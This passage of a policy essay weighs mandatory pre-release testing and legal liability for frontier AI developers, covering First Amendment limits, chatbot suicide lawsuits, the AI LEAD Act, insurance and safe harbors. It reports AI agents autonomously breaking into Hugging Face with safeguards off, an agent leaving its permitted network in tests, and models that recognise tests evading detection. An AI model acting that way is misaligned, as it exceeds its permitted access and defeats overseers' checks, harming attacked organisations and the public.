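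So the lack of capacity bears on when mandatory testing should start. If Congress required testing tomorrow, models would queue at an agency without a permanent director, and officials would either approve them with little scrutiny or hold them for months. Congress could fund the testers first and have the requirement take effect a year or two later. Private assessors paid market salaries could do some of the work, but Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants government review of the most advanced models, has said that outside audits alone are not enough.

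CAISI's commercial mission is another difficulty. NIST's budget request says the extra money would also promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An agency that has to help American models sell may hesitate to report that one of them is dangerous. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have therefore discussed moving the center to another department, such as Energy.

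### Delay, China and small developers

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that if Congress "just races in" to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". The strongest version of this argument rests on how short the American lead is. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on some tasks, according to SAN, though Moonshot said it trailed them overall. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), also argues that developers earn back their costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so every week of delay shortens that period. If the period is four months, a 30-day hold would take up a quarter of it.

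A 30-day wait shortens a developer's profitable period only if its competitors don't wait too. If every developer waits, the period starts and ends 30 days later. The competitors that don't wait are mainly foreign, and Congress could require the same test of any foreign company that sells access in the United States. Chinese models with free weights would remain a real exception. Delaying release also doesn't stop research, because the developer can keep using the model and training the next one.

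Delay is still a drawback, and a long delay is a serious one. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. A slow testing agency would also give whichever US developer it tested first a lead of weeks over the others.

The China argument can also be used to support mandatory testing. If a released model helps foreign hackers attack American power companies, the US lead in AI has helped its adversaries. AP's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that even Trump acknowledged the need for some regulation, while insisting that "whoever wins AI wins".

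Small developers also object that a company with billions in revenue can keep lawyers and a scarce assessor on retainer, while a lab of 12 engineers cannot, even if its model is better. The newsletter amuse on X makes this argument, drawing on a Cato Institute study by Joshua Levine that describes audits as a natural way for big companies to capture their regulators. The newsletter imagines a city that has in practice banned new bridges, because only three firms may inspect them, every appointment takes nine months, and engineers never learn why a design failed.

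The danger of a model should decide whether it is tested, and the government should pay for small developers' tests. This would be better than the usual answer, which exempts companies with little revenue however dangerous their models are. It would also help if, as the newsletter suggests, assessors published their waiting times and gave written reasons, and developers could take valid results from one assessor to another. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics fears that even the voluntary review could favour established companies. A published mandatory test might favour them less than a secret voluntary one.

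### An example with 20 releases a year

How much these objections matter depends on how often a test is wrong. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and one of them is dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it catches 0.8 dangerous models a year and misses 0.2, or one every five years. It also delays 1.9 of the 19 safe models, so about 70% of the 2.7 models it flags are safe.

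The numbers are invented, but they show what changes the result:

| | Dangerous models caught per year | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held up | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 30% |
| Better test (catches 95%, wrongly flags 2%) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 71% |
| Original test run twice, with a hold only if both runs flag the model | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 77% |
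| Original test, but only one release in 200 is dangerous | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 4% |

Running the test twice nearly eliminates false alarms but lets through more dangerous models. The figures in that row are calculated as if the two runs make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. In the last row, the test is as accurate as before, yet almost every model it flags is safe. People can therefore agree on how accurate the test is but disagree about the law because they disagree about how common dangerous models are.

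If each day's delay of a safe model cost $10 million and each dangerous model released did $1 billion of damage, the original test would prevent an average of $800 million of damage a year. If officials held each flagged model for 60 days while they investigated, false alarms would cost $1.14 billion and the law would do more harm than good. Resolving each case in 14 days would cut that cost to $266 million and make the law clearly worth having. The better test would be worth having even with 60-day holds, because it would prevent $950 million of damage for $228 million in delays.

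The size of the possible disaster matters more than any of these considerations. Amodei warned in September that a swarm like July's could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a dangerous model had only a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the original test with its 60-day holds would pay for itself.

The example so far assumes that only flagged models are delayed. If every model had to wait 30 days for its test, the 19 safe ones would lose a combined 570 days, costing $5.7 billion, far more than all the false alarms. A good law would give testers access while the developer is still finishing its own checks, and delay the launch only if the testers found a problem. The 80% is the least reliable number in the example, because a model that can recognise a test may be both more dangerous than most and harder to catch.

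### The First Amendment

A developer could argue that a law requiring approval before release is censorship. Courts call a rule that blocks speech in advance a prior restraint, and they are more hostile to it than to almost any other restriction on speech. A court would have to decide whether an AI model is speech at all and, if so, whether the government may require approval before its release.

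The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

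Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, which people read and discuss, but not the weights. The weights are instructions to a machine, and nobody chooses or reads their trillion numbers to communicate an idea. Scher works at MIRI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, so the two have a reason to find that restrictions are lawful, but they also present the best argument against their view. A language model's function is largely to produce language, so what it does is harder to separate from what it expresses than in the case of a DVD-unlocking program.

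A model's outputs have a stronger claim to protection because its users and readers have rights, even though the model itself almost certainly has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, whether or not its foreign authors had any rights. On that reasoning, a person who uses a model to write a pamphlet is speaking, and other people have a right to read the pamphlet. The argument that training a model involves editorial choices has some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Court held that social media companies make expressive choices when they select posts. However, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether that would hold if an AI system did the selecting.

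Outputs that trigger actions have a weaker claim to protection as speech. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), an appeals court let the government require registration from the seller of a trading program because customers were supposed to follow its buy and sell instructions mechanically. Commands that an AI agent sends to a power company's computers are even less like conversation.

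Congress would be safest assuming that a judge will find some protected speech in a model. Whether the law survives then depends on the kind of restraint it imposes. A ban on a particular publication is the hardest to defend. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it lost, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that it would have had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing what it said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after somebody else published similar information.

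Courts are more likely to uphold a licensing system that has safeguards. Maryland once required a censor's approval for every film. The Supreme Court struck that system down in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the censor could delay a film for too long without review by a judge. Mark and Scher draw four requirements from *Freedman* and later cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, review by a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The Court requires less of permit rules that have nothing to do with what people say, such as rules for booking a public park, but these still need adequate standards and a way to appeal.

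Whether a testing requirement restricts content is a close question, and the answer may depend on the test. Testing whether a model can break into a network measures conduct, but testing whether it will explain how to make a pathogen involves judging text, and a court could treat a law based on that test as a restriction on content. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny by showing that the law is narrowly written to serve a compelling interest. Most laws fail strict scrutiny, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court upheld a ban on giving even legal training to designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group in the case was about to attack. If testing is content-neutral, the government needs to show only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. Mark and Scher observed in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated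 destruction by AI. The break-ins of 2026 would give government lawyers some evidence, though none of a catastrophe.

Critics also worry that training a model to pass a safety test can change how it responds on other topics. The paper cites an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations. Safety training could likewise shift a model's political answers unintentionally. This risk is a reason to test for a short list of dangers and let the developer decide how to fix them. Courts should strike down a law that lets officials reject a model as "biased" or "harmful" in general.

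A law that only made developers run tests and report the results would not be a prior restraint, because they could release their models anyway. A law that blocked release until the tests were over would probably survive too, if it covered hacking and weapons, published its standards, set a short deadline and sent disputes quickly to a judge, though how quickly is open to argument. In a 1971 case about imported photographs, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. An emergency order that kept a model off the market for 45 days before a judge could review the order would be at risk of being struck down.

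Congress would run into trouble if it made the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 compulsory without changing it, because developers can't meet or contest a standard they aren't allowed to read. Congress could publish the kinds of ability being tested and keep only the test questions secret. The hardest case would be a researcher who wants to post weights online for free, since she is publishing without selling anything. Testing after release would also be least useful in that case.

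## Liability for harm caused by AI systems

Liability makes a developer pay for harm its model has caused, and it does not require an agency, a benchmark or a wait for approval. Much of the law already exists, because judges in each state have developed rules on accidents and defective goods over more than a century. Those rules apply to AI developers as they do to carmakers. But a lawsuit normally comes after the loss, so liability prevents harm only if developers expect to pay and take more care beforehand.

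### What a claimant must prove

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its files. The agent deletes part of a patient's record, and a doctor then gives her a drug she is allergic to. She could sue the developer on several grounds.

A person injured by an AI agent would usually sue the developer for negligence. She must show that the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care and failed to take it, and that the failure caused an injury the law compensates. To prove causation, she must show that she would have been unharmed if the developer had been careful, and that her injury was foreseeable enough that it is fair to make the developer pay. She must show that each point is more likely true than not. Carelessness would probably be the hardest to prove, because she would need evidence that a sensible developer would have tested the agent on similar jobs and found the problem.

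A product liability claim concerns the AI agent rather than its developer's conduct. The injured person must show that the agent was a product, that it was defective when the developer sold it, and that the defect caused the injury. This liability is called strict because the developer is liable even if it took every care. In practice, most courts find a design defective only if the seller could have adopted a reasonable alternative, such as making the agent ask before it deletes anything. The parties therefore often end up arguing about what a careful company would have done.

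Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for its neighbours' cracked walls even if its workers were careful and the dynamite had no defect. Courts reserve this rule for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Filing hospital records is not such an activity, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued that developing the most capable models should count as one.

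### The chatbot cases

The best-known tests of these theories concern suicides. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with a persona on Character.AI, a chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

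The defendants agreed to settle this case and four others in January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Conway's reasoning may persuade other judges but doesn't bind them, and the settlement left no ruling for an appeals court to confirm.

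*Raine v. OpenAI* has moved more slowly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT for any harm. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with about a dozen similar cases. By a hearing on 24 July there were about two dozen, the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last years (Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026)).

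Juries may be receptive to lawsuits over chatbots. Social media companies lost two trials in spring 2026 and face more over claims that they designed their platforms to hook young people (Field, 2026, *Product Liability Cases To Watch*). Lawyers suing over chatbots similarly try to blame the product's design rather than its words.

### Crimes committed with a model

Setzer and Raine used the chatbots themselves, but the victim of a cyberattack usually never used the model, and the harm results directly from a criminal's actions rather than the developer's. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but not when the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door can be liable for a burglary.

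One man's conversations with ChatGPT have led to cases of both kinds. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, of Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself. A case in state court concerns her death, and one in federal court concerns his. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The mother's case is closer to one over a cyberattack, because she had no part in the conversations.

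OpenAI has set out its defence most fully in suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that one victim's widow claims ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused gunman. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has also argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

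The argument about facts has good precedent. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the information in a book is not a product. But the court distinguished navigation charts, which pilots use as tools, and suggested that faulty software might count as a product. A model that explains a well-known hacking technique resembles the encyclopedia, while an agent that scans a power company's network, writes an attack program and runs it is much more like a tool.

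A developer would also struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable, since large developers test their models for hacking ability because they expect criminals to want it. The victims' bigger problem may be that negligence law generally doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away. If a cyberattack cut power to a city, an injured patient might have a claim while thousands of shops forced to close had none for their lost sales.

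### Harm done by an agent on its own

On 29 September 2026 a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime statute and Unfair Competition Law. LASST wants a court order against further break-ins and unsafe practices. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

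LASST's right to sue is harder to establish because the company attacked was Hugging Face, which has not joined the suit. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers can sue under the computer-crime statute, so LASST relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which covers conduct that other statutes make unlawful. Under that law, LASST must still have lost money or property. It claims that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory from a medical association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

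Knowledge is the harder question, because the computer-crime statute punishes people who break in knowingly. LASST alleges that the agents acted knowingly, and that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew or deliberately avoided knowing. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* that the group also accuses OpenAI of already knowing that its agents were out of control. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But the claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and a court may be unwilling to treat a model's "knowledge" as its developer's.

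A negligence claim by Hugging Face would avoid that problem. Hugging Face would only have to show that a reasonable developer who had switched off safeguards that normally limit hacking would have isolated the agents better.

### The AI LEAD Act

A federal bill would remove some of these obstacles. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025. It treats AI systems as products and creates a federal right to sue. A developer would be liable if any of the following caused the claimant harm:

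- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The system didn't match a specific promise that the developer had made about it.
- The system was unreasonably dangerous when sold, whether people used it properly or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last ground imposes strict liability, so the developer would pay even if it had "exercised all possible care". The definition of harm includes financial injury, which would help the shops that closed in the blackout. "Design" covers training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily deny responsibility for an ability it had not expected. It also could not use its terms of service to waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit its liability. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the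 company that deployed the system could have to pay instead.

The bill is poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack. Strict liability under the bill depends on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI had not sold or distributed the agents it was testing. Hugging Face also might not be able to sue, because the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, even though the bill's definition of a claimant is broad enough to include companies. The bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative design for negligence claims but not for strict liability claims, which may be a drafting error.

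The act would apply to harm that happened before Congress passed it. In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg writes that this could be unfair to developers and raise due process problems. The act would displace only conflicting state law, and states could keep stronger protections. Like the testing bills, it will expire with the current Congress unless it passes first, and Durbin is retiring. But interest in AI liability continues. In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for liability rules and a power to halt dangerous models, according to Lau and colleagues.

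### Proposals to limit liability

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026, by contrast, favours limiting liability. It recommends that Congress avoid "open-ended liability", but only in the part on protecting children, on the grounds that vague rules about content would produce excessive litigation. Its proposal to stop states penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (quoted from AGORA's copy) could limit liability much more.

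It is unclear whether an ordinary negligence suit would count as a penalty. The framework would let states keep their general laws, and negligence law is one of them. If Congress used "penalize" to mean only fines, the Florida State University suits could continue. If the word also covered damages, victims of a crime committed with a model might have no claim against the developer, no matter how careless it had been. Congress gave gun makers broad protection of this kind in 2005, with exceptions that include some knowing violations of the law.

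A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would protect a frontier developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had published its safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published its plan but was careless would owe nothing for the largest disasters, which are the most important to prevent, while remaining liable for smaller ones.

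### How much care is enough

Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), after a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Under his test, a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

Suppose outside testing of a new model would take two weeks and cost the developer $20 million, including the delay. Without the test, there is a 1% chance that somebody will use the model to cause a $5 billion blackout, which is an expected loss of $50 million. If the test would remove the danger, the developer has a duty to run it. Real tests miss things, so the cost should be compared with the loss the test would prevent. If it catches 60% of such dangers, it prevents an expected $30 million of damage and is still worth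 the cost. If it catches only 30%, it prevents an expected $15 million, and skipping it would not be negligent.

Nobody can measure the 1% with any confidence, and jurors usually hear about reasonable care instead of a formula. Developers would probably defend themselves by pointing to what the rest of the industry does, but Hand rejected that defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, which would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

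### Disasters that would bankrupt the developer

Liability works less well when the developer can't pay for all the harm. Suppose a release carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected cost is $1 billion, so removing the danger is worth up to that much. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would reject a $300 million precaution that Hand's rule requires. Victims might recover even less than $100 billion, because much of an AI developer's value is expected future profit, which would vanish after such a disaster.

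Congress could make developers buy insurance, as most states do with drivers. If this company had to buy $50 billion of cover on top of its own assets, and the premium equalled the expected payout, it would pay $50 million and its total expected cost would rise to $150 million. The insurer would also have a reason to insist on testing and to charge careless developers more. But insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base a price on, and $1 trillion is roughly the combined capital of all American property and casualty insurers. Compulsory insurance would do more good with a start-up that has $5 million in the bank and could cause $200 million of damage.

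The nuclear industry has a larger scheme, set up by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The act caps liability at that total, and Congress undertakes to consider what to do about any damage above it. Victims therefore have a reliable source of money, and each operator has a reason to care about safety at the others' reactors.

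The same cap would make the incentive problem worse for AI. A developer liable for at most $16 billion would face an expected loss of $16 million in the example, much less than the $100 million it faces from the threat of bankruptcy. Nuclear operators must be careful anyway because a federal agency licenses and inspects their reactors, but frontier developers have no such regulator. There are also far fewer frontier developers to share the cost. Five companies would have to contribute $20 billion each to reach $100 billion.

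Weil's proposal deals with the incentive more directly by having courts add punitive damages when a small accident shows that the developer took a much larger risk. In the example, bankruptcy leaves $900 million of the expected loss for others to bear. If the same carelessness has a one-in-10 chance of causing a small accident, damages of $9 billion after that accident, which the developer could afford to pay, would add the missing $900 million to its expected costs.

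Courts could not easily do this under present law. Punitive damages normally require malice, recklessness or something similar, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's award would be 900 times as large. In 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done the victim much more harm. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and most people threatened by an AI disaster would be outside the case. Even with a new statute, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

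Mandatory testing has an advantage over liability when a disaster could cause more damage than the developer can pay for, because the developer has to take the precaution anyway.

### Innovation, open models and causation

Lawsuits can drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s several American companies stopped making childhood vaccines after suits over injuries, and Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that compensates families without proof of fault. AI developers could similarly argue that liability threatens useful models. If a model helps scientists find a cure, its developer collects only a small part of the benefit, but the developer could have to pay for all the harm the model does.

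*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, quotes Durbin's answer to the objection that liability would hinder innovation: "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". Negligence law allows for that, because a developer that took reasonable care is not liable. The objection is stronger against the AI LEAD Act's strict liability provision, particularly because the bill defines an AI system broadly enough to include a spam filter. Congress could limit strict liability to frontier models and catastrophic harm.

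Open models raise a different problem, because a developer that publishes its weights earns nothing from most users and can't monitor them. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer would escape strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification only if it had not reasonably anticipated the change. Developers know that people strip the safeguards from open models, so this exception might protect very few developers. An American company that ran a foreign open model could also be held liable in place of a developer that no court could reach.

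The best reply is that publishing a model is a decision that requires care, and more care when nobody can reverse it. That standard would create little liability risk for a university releasing a small translation model, but much more for a company publishing a model that can break into hospital computer systems. Liability would still do little to deter a developer abroad with no American assets.

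Causation is the hardest of these problems. A hacker may have used three models, a textbook and his own experience, and a victim has to show that the attack would not have happened without one particular model. Often nobody knows who the hacker was. The developer's records may identify him if he used a hosted service, but no such records exist for a model he ran on his own computer. Congress could require developers to keep records for a time, or make a developer disprove causation if it skipped a required test. Many victims of attacks with open models would probably go uncompensated under any rule based on fault.

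### Test results as evidence

A test report can prove that the developer knew of the danger, which is the evidence a negligence claim most often lacks. If testers found that an agent left its permitted network in three runs out of 100, and the developer released it unchanged, a jury would readily find that a later break-in by the agent was foreseeable. The developer might also face punitive damages.

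Claimants already use AI developers' own documents against them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who died after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan for coming off her epilepsy drugs. OpenAI's published rules for its models put a firm limit on reproducing copyrighted text but a weaker one on medical advice. Her parents argue that this shows the company knew how to build the safeguard she needed.

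This use of evidence may discourage voluntary testing. A cautious lawyer could advise a developer not to test for problems that it can't fix before launch. Failing to test can itself be negligent, but a claimant would find that harder to prove than a case based on a bad test result in the company's files. If a statute required the test, the developer could no longer choose to skip it. A safety rule also makes a claimant's case easier to prove. Under the AI LEAD Act's negligence provisions, a court would have to treat a system that violated a safety rule as defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce.

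### Safe harbors for developers that pass

A safe harbor rewards testing by protecting a developer that meets a stated standard from some liability. The protection can be complete, or a presumption of reasonable care that a claimant may overcome, as in the early draft of California's SB 813. The AI LEAD Act offers less protection than either, because a court could consider a developer's compliance with safety rules and still find the system defective.

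Medical device law shows how strong a complete safe harbor can be. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient whose balloon catheter burst during heart surgery couldn't sue under state law over its design or label, because the FDA had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding requirements of their own. The Court read "requirements" to include the duties that people enforce through ordinary lawsuits. A federal AI testing law with similar wording could abolish most claims against developers even if its sponsors never mentioned liability.

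Complete protection makes sense only if the test is very good, and current tests can't prove that a model is safe. Complete protection would also weaken a developer's reason to repair flaws that appear after release. A presumption is more reasonable, provided that it covers only the dangers the test examined. A developer that passed a hacking test would have some protection after a cyberattack but none if its model gave a patient fatal advice about her medicine. A developer should lose the presumption if it hid information from the testers, or if it learned of a way around the model's safeguards and left the model on sale.
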